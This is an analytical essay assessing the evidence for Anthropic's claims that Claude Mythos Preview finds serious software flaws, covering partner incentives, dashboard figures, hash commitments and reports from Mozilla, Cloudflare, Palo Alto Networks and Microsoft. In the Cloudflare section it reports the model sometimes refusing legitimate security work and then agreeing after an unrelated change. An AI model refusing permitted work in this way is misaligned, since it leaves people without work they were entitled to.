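| Apple | Makes widely used operating systems and a web browser |

At least six of the eleven therefore have a financial tie to Anthropic beyond using the model. An investor that publicly says that Anthropic's best-known claim is exaggerated reduces the value of its own shares while the company prepares for a stock market listing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a more immediate interest because participants can buy access to Mythos Preview through them. Once the free credits run out, participants pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that they send to the model and $125 per million that it produces.

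The security vendors' interests are less clear. Customers who fear AI attacks may buy more protection, so a vendor has a reason to leave an exaggerated warning uncorrected. But a model that finds flaws cheaply might replace some of what these vendors sell, and a vendor worried about that would have a reason to point out the model's weaknesses.

Embarrassment explains why partners might not confirm Anthropic's claim better than it explains why they might not dispute it. A company that supports the claim with evidence has to admit that the model found serious flaws in its products. A company that disputes it could say that the model found very little, which makes its code look good, though some would avoid saying so because it invites attackers to prove them wrong. Because admitting flaws is embarrassing, a partner's detailed account of its own is more credible.

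Partners may also fear losing access, even if Anthropic never threatens them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, warned that auditors with early access to a model might seem to risk losing it if they shared unflattering results. In May other companies envied Glasswing's partners, although Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI were already offering counterparts to large organisations such as European banks. A partner that can buy a similar model elsewhere has less to fear. Anthropic's wider access tiers, which opened in October, should also make partners more willing to criticise, because a place in the programme is now less exclusive.

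This suggests that *q* differs from claim to claim. Microsoft would have strong reasons to object if Anthropic invented a critical flaw in Windows, because the story would hurt Microsoft's business. For the claim that Mythos Preview is far better than cheaper tools, 0.05 seems more realistic than 0.3 for most of these companies. At that value, silence should change a reader's mind only a little.

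### Customers, rivals and charities

A sceptic can object that partners are customers rather than independent testers, who would have no stake in the result, decide what to test, and publish the outcome whatever it was. Anthropic chose its partners and gave them credits to look for bugs in their own systems. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose whom to protect, but it doesn't select for people who are good at testing AI models or willing to publish an awkward result. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, object more broadly to leaving such decisions to a for-profit corporation. Their complaint is about power rather than the accuracy of the claim, but the two are connected because Anthropic also chooses who can contradict it when it chooses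 who gets access.

The usual reply is that the partners include rivals and public-interest bodies. Google, the best example of a rival, has its own security researchers and models to compare with Mythos Preview, and it would benefit if customers thought less of Anthropic. But it would also lose money as an Anthropic investor, reseller and supplier. And since Google markets powerful models too, it might not want to encourage the idea that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do. OpenAI had a simpler motive to find fault, but it was not a launch partner. On the day of the announcement, Willison wrote that it would be great to see OpenAI involved, since its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities.

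The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports open-source software, so it has no share price to protect. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, its chief executive, Zemlin, called the programme "a major step" and warned that attackers might gain an advantage while the industry adapts. He pointed to attack tools already in use that criminals had written with AI assistance. His endorsement is probably sincere, but those tools are evidence of a general danger from AI, not of what Mythos Preview can do. The foundation also has a reason to welcome the programme even if Anthropic exaggerated, because the programme gives open-source maintainers money and help.

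The Pentagon's behaviour may be better evidence than any endorsement. Babu reported in May that the Defense Department was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while racing to stop relying on Anthropic. An organisation that wants to leave a supplier has little reason to do it a favour, so the department's continued use of the model suggests that it found the model useful. It might have found a less capable model useful too.

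Quotations in a developer's own announcement deserve less weight. About 50 organisations had access in April. If only a quarter of them had liked the model, Anthropic could still have collected a dozen favourable comments without misquoting anyone. A reader would learn more from knowing how many partners Anthropic asked and how many declined. Measurements from a partner's own tests are also better evidence than praise, particularly if they include disappointing results.

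### The partners OpenAI named for GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI also withheld a model over possible harm and named outside partners. The model, GPT-2, could continue a piece of text with coherent paragraphs. In February OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

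By August OpenAI had named four research partners, all academic. Cornell University studied whether readers believed text from the model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. OpenAI had asked these partners to study the model's dangers and flaws, whereas Anthropic asked its partners to secure their own software.

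OpenAI also published a generic version of its agreement, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and they could not publish without written approval. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, so the agreement gave it no right to block a paper for finding the model harmless. Other terms favoured OpenAI. Either side could end the arrangement at 30 days' notice, and the partner's liability was unlimited while OpenAI's was limited. These terms might have made a cautious university reluctant to quarrel with OpenAI, but outsiders could read the summary and judge how free the partners were.

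The Cornell study bore most directly on whether to release the full model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch used stories that OpenAI had generated with each of the three larger versions. Every story continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average score on a combined scale from 1 to 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

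Kreps and McCain found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions, and concluded that the full model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse than the one OpenAI had already released. They expected the gap to become significant with more respondents, and noted that the full model's best stories scored higher. Their test covered only one news topic and measured whether people found a story credible, not whether a disinformation campaign would succeed.

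Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. They generated about 50 texts from each resulting model, and these mostly kept to the ideology of the source material. In a small trial, an existing detector of machine-written text did much worse on the fine-tuned models' output. The study supported OpenAI's original worry by showing a specific way to misuse the model.

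The partners produced evidence on both sides, so nobody had to infer anything from their silence. MIT Technology Review observed that they had put numbers on previously speculative threats. But only two of the four had papers in the appendices to OpenAI's November report. The absence of papers from Oregon and Texas isn't evidence that either university agreed or disagreed with OpenAI, because the company described partner research as still under way.

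OpenAI used the Cornell research to argue first for caution and later for release. In August it wrote that research on how convincing the text was, including an earlier Cornell study, made it "generally more cautious" about releasing such models. In November it cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full one, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but this had declined by mid-May and few of them seemed to understand the technology. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

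The feared misuse had not visibly occurred by the time OpenAI released the full model. That makes the February warning look excessive as a forecast for those nine months, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless, and Middlebury's results suggest it wasn't. Outsiders had also made the restriction less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was still withholding.

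## The developer's own figures

Most partners were quiet in the first weeks, so Anthropic supplied most of the early numbers about Mythos Preview. The most useful ones describe a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read open-source code and look up its patches, so outsiders can check this scan more easily than partners' findings in private products.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

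On 22 May, Anthropic reported that the model had produced 23,019 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws, counted before any human checked them. The table shows how many passed each later stage.

| Stage | Number | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 | Six security firms, in a few cases Anthropic |
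| Valid | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| High or critical and reported to maintainers | 530 | Reviewers, maintainers or the model |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers, as counted by Anthropic |

Each number down to the 1,094 is part of the one above it. The 530 is not part of the 1,094, because it includes 175 flaws that only the model had rated, which Anthropic passed on unchecked to maintainers who had asked for raw reports. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Adding these to the 530 gives 1,357, which is 263 more than reviewers had confirmed. The 175 unchecked flaws account for most of the difference. The other 88 may be flaws that the model rated medium or low and reviewers moved up, but Anthropic doesn't explain them. The Hacker News (2026) gave the number of valid flaws as 1,726 rather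 than 1,587, for reasons that are unclear.

Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. No human reviewer had checked 1,129 (71%) of those reports. These figures come from the dashboard text, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The 90-day disclosure period had only begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic relies on Claude to detect those fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it is too low, because it leaves out slow cases that are still unpatched.

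Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the data "fishy" and Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

### The estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

Anthropic used these figures to predict that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws even if the model found nothing more. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of 1,752, or 62.4%, and 62.4% of 6,202 is 3,873.

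If the 1,752 were a random sample, the usual formula gives the margin of error. With *p* = 0.624 and *n* = 1,752, the 95% range is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.624 ± 0.023.

So the true share would probably be between 60% and 65%, and the number of serious flaws between about 3,700 and 4,000. Reviewers had already checked more than a quarter of the 6,202, and accounting for that narrows the range slightly.

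That margin covers only random sampling error. It assumes that each of the 6,202 flaws was equally likely to reach a reviewer, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the launch, that Anthropic sent the highest-severity bugs to professional reviewers. The early cases may have been unusually clear as a result. The model's mistakes also tend to cluster within a project. If it misunderstood what one program is supposed to allow, it may have misjudged dozens of flaws in that program, and the true margin would then be wider than the calculated one.

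Nobody had checked the other 4,450 flaws. If reviewers would confirm a share *r* of them, the total is 1,094 + 4,450*r*. That is about 2,900 if *r* is 40% and about 2,000 if it is 20%. If reviewers confirmed none of them, the total would still be 1,094. Anthropic therefore needs the extrapolation to support the figure of 3,900, but not to support the claim that the model found a large number of serious flaws.

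Anthropic based its April claim of "thousands" of serious flaws on a much smaller sample. Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers read 198 reports, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. They extrapolated from this to over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones, but said they could not be certain of the ratings. The sentence about "thousands" in the main announcement did not include this caveat.

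The larger review in May produced less favorable results. Reviewers kept 1,094 of the 1,587 valid flaws (69%) in the top two levels. In the April sample, they had changed the level of only 11%.

More recent data show how strongly selection can affect such a rate. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. As of 2 November, outside firms had rated 1,430 of the listed findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The firms also rated 1,373 of these, or 96%, high or critical. Newer models may have rated severity better, but one would also expect 96% from a list that leaves out most of the findings Anthropic decided not to report.

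### Who did the checking, and what "valid" meant

Anthropic calls the six firms independent, but it hired them. As with auditors paid by the companies they audit, the worry is that a firm that rejects too many findings may not get the next contract. But maintainers see the reports that a firm approves, and they will complain if those reports are baseless.

Anthropic (2026) explains on its dashboard that its count of "valid" findings also includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported, as well as "won't fix" findings. In the latter, the bug exists but the maintainer is unlikely to deal with it, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic doesn't publish how many valid findings fall into either group. It does warn that the count is only "one proxy for impact" and that the number of patches is more reliable.

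Anthropic's figures partly answer Khlaaf's complaint in April that the false-positive rate was missing. Of the flaws that the model rated as serious and that people had checked by 22 May, 9.4% were not real. The share that were either not real or already known must be higher, but only Anthropic and its reviewers can know by how much.

Maintainers are a better check on severity than contractors, because they know their own software and Anthropic doesn't pay them for a verdict. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings for findings that had both. Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model has no access to. That is plausible, but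 it means readers can learn little from a count of flaws "rated high or critical by the model" about how many the maintainers would call serious.

### Later counts

The number of candidates rose to 26,153 in late August and to 37,966 on 2 November. By then outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and accepted 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches.

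These figures can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone, because they include findings from other Claude models and from as early as November 2025. They do give some support to the May estimate. If reviewers had checked the best findings first, the share of valid ones should have fallen as they went on, but it rose slightly. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the May rate covered only flaws that the model had rated as serious, while the November rate covers all severities.

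The patch numbers are less reassuring. In May, Anthropic could say that maintainers had not had time to fix the flaws. By November, more than five months had passed since it reported the first 1,596. Even if all 629 known patches were for that first batch, they would cover only 39% of it. Some maintainers will have fixed flaws without announcing it. Others may be too busy, or may not think the flaws are worth fixing. The dashboard doesn't show how many flaws fall under each explanation.

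Anthropic was also a bottleneck. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings had gone to maintainers through the reviewing firms. The company blamed limited capacity, though some of the remaining findings were duplicates that needed no report. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic.

Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, to maintainers without an outside check. In May it said it did this when maintainers asked, but in November it gave such requests as only one of the reasons. Carlini and colleagues had promised in April that Anthropic would announce any loosening of its human review in advance.

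Anthropic has publicly corrected its own figures. Three of its totals were lower in November than in October, mainly because many of the reported findings duplicated the company's earlier ones, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Counting CVE identifiers is no more reliable, because one finding can have more than one identifier. The dashboard lists both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386 under a single finding in the FreeBSD operating system.

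### Committing to a secret report

The hashes that Anthropic published for unpatched flaws are commitments to files that it will reveal later. The method works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw, or the code of an exploit, and keeps the file secret.
2. It computes the file's hash with a public formula called SHA-3. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different hash.
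3. It publishes the hash.
4. After the disclosure period, it publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, this is the file that Anthropic had at the time.

Attackers learn nothing from the hash, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to the file. Anthropic can't swap the file either, because it would have needed to prepare two files with the same hash, which would take around 2<sup>112</sup> attempts for the version of SHA-3 in the launch post.

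Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes on 7 April, including ones for web browser exploits, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. This didn't break Anthropic's promise, because 135 days from the date of the post ran until 20 August. One of the cryptography flaws had become public on the day of the launch, so Anthropic had presumably reported it by then and had to publish the document by 20 August at the latest. Outsiders couldn't work out the deadlines for the others without knowing when Anthropic had contacted the makers. VulnCheck pointed out in June that the waiting periods, extensions and exceptions in the company's general disclosure policy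 make the timetable hard to follow.

The ledger Anthropic started in May improves on the April list. By 2 November it had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had opened some of them, including the wolfSSL certificate flaw. An opened entry links to the original file, so readers can recompute the hash. The file contains the severity ratings from when Anthropic computed the hash and steps for reproducing the flaw. If a firm later changes its rating, the page shows both ratings.

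A published hash proves that a file existed by the day the hash appeared in public. That day can be later than the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records. Garrity found that Anthropic did not update the ledger between 22 May and late August, when it added a large batch at once. If an entry is dated June but first appeared in August, its hash proves only that the file existed by August.

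Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even if a report is genuine, its severity rating is someone's opinion. The hash would also be the same whether the model found the flaw alone, had help from an expert, or played no part.

A dishonest company could also use commitments to hide failures, by committing to a hundred guesses and revealing only the ten that proved right. Anthropic guards against this to some extent by promising never to remove a hash and by marking the entries it withdraws. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries against 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt the true-positive rate of 91.4% that Anthropic was then claiming. That inference is weak, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a report and has to compute a new hash. His stronger point was that Anthropic claimed 421 patches on the dashboard when the ledger showed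 only 202 fixed findings.

In November, more than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidates had no entry in the ledger, which is a bigger gap in the record. Hashes will never show whether most of these candidates are false.

### Ottenheimer's objections

Six days after the launch, Davi Ottenheimer objected in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on his security blog flyingpenguin, that Anthropic's 244-page system card gave only seven pages to cybersecurity. By his account, those pages contained no count of newly discovered flaws, no list of CVEs, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. The number "thousands" appeared only in the announcement and the launch post. He concluded that Anthropic's publicists were using a figure that its researchers had not endorsed.

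The launch post contradicts that conclusion. Carlini and more than two dozen colleagues signed it, and it includes the "thousands" figure and the 198 reviews behind it. Ottenheimer was right that the evidence was thin and came entirely from Anthropic. The company has since published much of what he found missing, including a false-positive rate in May and a list of CVEs on the dashboard.

Ottenheimer also complained that the system card never mentions fuzzers, automated tools that feed programs huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. The launch post does discuss them, and reports a test on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a public service that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused a single crash at level 3 and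 none above it. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Those programs had already been fuzzed heavily, so the result suggests that the model can find bugs fuzzers miss. But Anthropic didn't compare the model with a fuzzer given the same time and money, so his objection still has merit.

Ottenheimer's best point concerns the 181 Firefox exploits. According to the system card passages he quotes, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and let it try each group five times. It succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, but "almost every successful run" used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate dropped from 72.4% to 4.4%. Anyone who pictured 181 different holes in Firefox was therefore misled. Ottenheimer also argued that the model was hardly better than its predecessors, but that doesn't follow, because Opus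 4.6 had managed only two exploits in its own Firefox test. The results show a large advance in exploiting a couple of promising bugs, but are much weaker evidence of an advance in exploiting others.

In June, Ottenheimer (2026), in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, compared 75 fixes with 23,019 reported vulnerabilities from the open-source scan, a rate of 0.3%. This comparison is unfair because the 75 fixes are for serious flaws only, while the 23,019 include every severity, and maintainers had not been told about most of them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (14%), and 97 of the 1,596 reported to them across all severities (6%). Those rates are still low. Ottenheimer was right that the 90.6% accuracy figure applies to the 1,752 flaws that people had checked and can't simply be extended to the other 21,000.

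In the same assessment, Ottenheimer disputes that the best-known FreeBSD flaw was a discovery. He writes that MIT had fixed the shared code in 2007 and that FreeBSD imported the unfixed version a year later. He believes the model had seen the fix in training, but offers no direct evidence. The possibility still weakens an argument by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that finding a previously unknown flaw must be a genuine discovery because the flaw can't have been in the training data. The fix to MIT's copy of the code could have been in that data. Whether or not the model had seen the fix, FreeBSD servers were open to attack until somebody noticed the flaw.

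Ottenheimer also objected that Anthropic had published no steps for reproducing its findings. The launch post explains several flaws in enough detail for a specialist to follow, but it includes no ready-made exploit for the new ones. Opened ledger entries now include reproduction steps, but only a hash of the exploit file.

### The report due in July

Anthropic's promised 90-day report on Project Glasswing was due by 6 July. Ottenheimer told readers to put off any decision that depended on the model's abilities until then. He said that a verified list of CVEs with steps to reproduce them would change his mind, and that a report repeating figures the model had graded would confirm his suspicions.

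Anthropic may never have published a separate July report. A reader commenting on flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had met the deadline, and nobody answered. Garrity, who had followed the programme since April, reviewed its published record around the start of September and cited the May update and the ledger, but no July report. Anthropic discussed Project Glasswing again on 21 August, but in a product post announcing wider access and a $35 million fund for open-source security.

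Anthropic's May update was public, came out on day 45, and covered both findings and fixes, so the company could argue that it had kept its promise early. But it called this "an initial update" and said that much more detail would follow once patches were in wide use. Protecting users is a good reason for holding back details of unpatched flaws in July. It doesn't explain why the ledger did not change from May to late August, since the ledger needs to show only hashes and dates for such flaws.

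The dashboard, which names flaws and gives steps to reproduce them, now comes closest to what Ottenheimer asked for. In November it still listed fewer than half of the 230 CVEs that Anthropic counted, and it covers only open-source software.

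## What partners with access reported

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without announcing it. Readers therefore depend on what partners choose to publish.

Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, has published the most detailed account. It had worked with Anthropic since February and received an early version of Mythos Preview, though it was not one of the eleven launch partners.

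### The 271 flaws in Firefox 150

In April, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Two weeks later, Mozilla reported in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that it had rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases. It had fixed 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026. The table shows how Mozilla found the 423 bugs. It gives three figures as "about 37" because Mozilla said only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

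| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Bugs fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla usually keeps bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. This time it made 12 public early. One describes a 20-year-old bug in the code that handles XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Another describes a bug that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows overflows a number that Firefox stores in 16 bits.

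Specialists can check these 12 reports, but they can't use them to estimate how good the others were, because Mozilla picked the 12 in a way it called "somewhat arbitrary" and didn't label them by model. Better evidence that the 271 flaws were real is that Mozilla's engineers fixed all of them. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, and a company is unlikely to put that much work into fixing bugs that don't exist.

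Mozilla did not say how many of the model's reports its engineers had rejected, so its account gives no false-positive rate.

### Why readers counted only three

Some readers thought the real number was much smaller than 271. A commenter on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) noted that the Firefox 150 release notes listed only three bugs as found with Claude, and rated only one of those high severity.

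The commenter had counted correctly, but those three bugs are not part of the 271. Anthropic's own researchers had found them and sent them to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Mozilla gives each outside report its own CVE and names the finder. It puts the bugs that its own staff find into large groups, and each group gets a single CVE. The security advisory for Firefox 150 had 41 CVE entries, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, and three of them were groups of this kind:

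| CVE | Bugs |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The total is higher than 271 because Mozilla's staff also found bugs with fuzzers, by hand and with other models. Outsiders can see that the groups exist, but they can't check that Mythos Preview found 271 of the 316 until Mozilla opens the rest of the reports.

### What a "high" rating means

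Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and cause a dangerous type of crash. A typical example is a use-after-free, in which the program keeps using memory it has already released. Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit such a bug with enough effort, so it generally spends its time finding and fixing more bugs rather than building an exploit to check.

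This policy is sensible for a browser maker, but it means the 180 high ratings don't represent 180 working attacks. An attacker usually needs several flaws to escape Firefox's sandbox and take over the computer. Several of the 12 opened reports describe ways out of the sandbox, but they assume that the attacker has already taken control inside it through another bug. Mozilla let the model rewrite the sandboxed part of Firefox to simulate this.

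Human researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared JavaScript objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects. Mozilla also reported that, according to its logs, the models tried this method many times and the lock stopped them. Their failure counts in favour of Firefox's defences. It also makes Mozilla's account more believable, since a company writing an advertisement would probably have left it out.

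### Would the older model have found them too?

In February, a scan of nearly 6,000 Firefox files with Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 of these as security flaws and fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic later cited the increase from 22 to 271 as evidence of Mythos Preview's performance.

But the method changed as well as the model. Mozilla says that Anthropic sent it the February findings, and that it built its own harness only after fixing them. The new harness creates and runs test cases, so it can discard suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. Mozilla first used it with Opus 4.6, found what it called "an impressive amount" of previously unknown flaws, and later switched to Mythos Preview.

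Let *x* be the number of flaws that Opus 4.6 would have found with the new harness and the same amount of scanning as Mythos Preview. The increase then splits into two factors:

271/22 = (*x*/22) × (271/*x*).

The first factor is the gain from the harness and extra scanning, and the second is the gain from the model. If *x* is 88, the harness and scanning multiplied the number of flaws found by 4 and the model by about 3. If *x* is 30, they multiplied it by only 1.4 and the model by 9. Mozilla has not published *x*.

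In April, Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of Mozilla's fixes and other models in the same harness for about 37. Mozilla may have used Mythos Preview for most of the scanning, which could explain the gap. But Mozilla had already removed the bugs found with Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview had fewer easy ones left to find. My best reading is that the newer model was considerably better, though nobody outside Mozilla can calculate by how much.

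In a fair comparison, testers would start both models on the same version of Firefox, before anyone had fixed the bugs either model found. They would give both the same harness, list of files and budget, spend equal effort adapting the harness to each, and run each model several times. Engineers would then judge the reports without knowing which model had written them. The testers would have to decide whether to equalise tokens or cost, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money.

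Anthropic's test with the 181 Firefox exploits holds the bugs and the harness fixed, but it measures how well the models exploit known crashes, not how well they find flaws. Anthropic also designed and ran the test, and nobody had independently repeated it by September, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

### Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and others

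The table lists the main early figures from five other companies with access. Cloudflare runs a network that protects websites, and Oracle sells databases and business software. Neither was a named launch partner.

| Company | Figure | Published by | Baseline | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Anthropic | No earlier count | No |
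| Palo Alto Networks | 26 CVEs covering 75 flaws | The company | Usually fewer than 5 CVEs a month | Partly, in its advisories |
| Microsoft | 137 flaws fixed in May | The company | Its earlier monthly totals | The fixes, but not which model found the flaws |
| Oracle | Finds and fixes flaws "multiple times faster" | Anthropic | Not stated | No |
| Cisco | 1.8 billion lines of code scanned in 8 weeks | The company | Its own estimate of 8 years | No |

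Anthropic said that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before, and gave Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs as an example. It added that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than human testers', but gave no figure for either. Four days earlier, Cloudflare had published its own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), which says the company scanned more than 50 of its code repositories but gives no bug count.

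Cloudflare's account is still useful because the company ran other leading models through the same harness. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned better than Cloudflare had expected, but they usually stopped before combining the bugs into a working attack. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit, and Cloudflare called the model "a real step forward".

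Cloudflare decided against a numerical benchmark because it thought the models were too different to compare cleanly. That is a weak reason, since Cloudflare could have counted how many bugs each model found and how many of those it turned into exploits. The harness may also have favoured Mythos Preview, because Cloudflare had used that model to adapt the harness to the model's own strengths.

Cloudflare also listed several problems. Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate work and then agreed to the same request after an unrelated change. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

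Palo Alto Networks reported its results on 13 May. In *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, the company's chief product officer, Klarich (2026), wrote that AI models had found most of the flaws in that month's security advisories. But the company had used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos, and he didn't say which model found which flaws.

Klarich told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws (*Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, 2026). This is one of the few direct comparisons by a launch partner, and it does not favour Anthropic. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that competitors would need 6 to 12 months to catch up. But Klarich published no scores to support the comparison, so it deserves about as much weight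 as his praise.

The company reported to Axios a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, which varied widely depending on the information its researchers gave the models. It also said the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time, but it did not say for which flaws or against what defences.

Palo Alto's comparison with an ordinary month favors the models. The 75 flaws came from a first full scan of more than 130 products, so they include some that may have been there for years, while an ordinary month brings in mostly new discoveries. Readers would need the numbers from later scans to see how much the models speed up the work in the long run.

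Palo Alto publishes its advisories, so Ottenheimer could check the count. In flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, he found 23 CVEs for that day instead of 26. Three of the 23 were in a product line from CyberArk, a company Palo Alto had bought and whose flaws Klarich said he had excluded. Ottenheimer couldn't explain the missing entries but thought Palo Alto might be holding some back to coordinate with another company.

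Ottenheimer also pointed out that Palo Alto rated none of the 23 flaws critical and only three high. Palo Alto uses its own labels, under which a flaw scoring 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale, can be "medium". The standard CVSS bands call scores from 7 to 8.9 high and scores of 9 or more critical. By those bands, 20 of the 23 flaws would be high or critical, based on the scores in Ottenheimer's own table.

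Ottenheimer argued that ordinary code-checking tools have found flaws of these types for 20 years. That is a reasonable suspicion, but he didn't show that such a tool would have found these particular flaws, and Palo Alto presumably already had such tools.

### Lukewarm reports from Microsoft and Cisco

Microsoft (2026) thanked Anthropic in April for early access to Mythos Preview but gave no results. It told CRN that its April security update did not reflect "a significant increase in AI‑driven discoveries" (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). It had credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. The update came too soon after the launch to be much evidence about Mythos Preview, since large companies need time to test their fixes.

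In May, Anthropic accurately quoted Microsoft's prediction that its monthly updates would "continue trending larger for some time", but left out an important qualification. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) also said that the rise in reported flaws was "not driven by any one model or any one change", and credited outside researchers, automation and years of investment along with AI. It added that the AI models were mostly finding familiar types of flaw, though in code that Microsoft's staff had already studied closely.

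Microsoft also had its own scanner, MDASH, which uses several models. It helped find 16 of the 137 flaws Microsoft fixed in May (12%), according to Techzine's *Microsoft patches 137 vulnerabilities and deploys AI scanner*. Microsoft did not say whether Mythos Preview had contributed.

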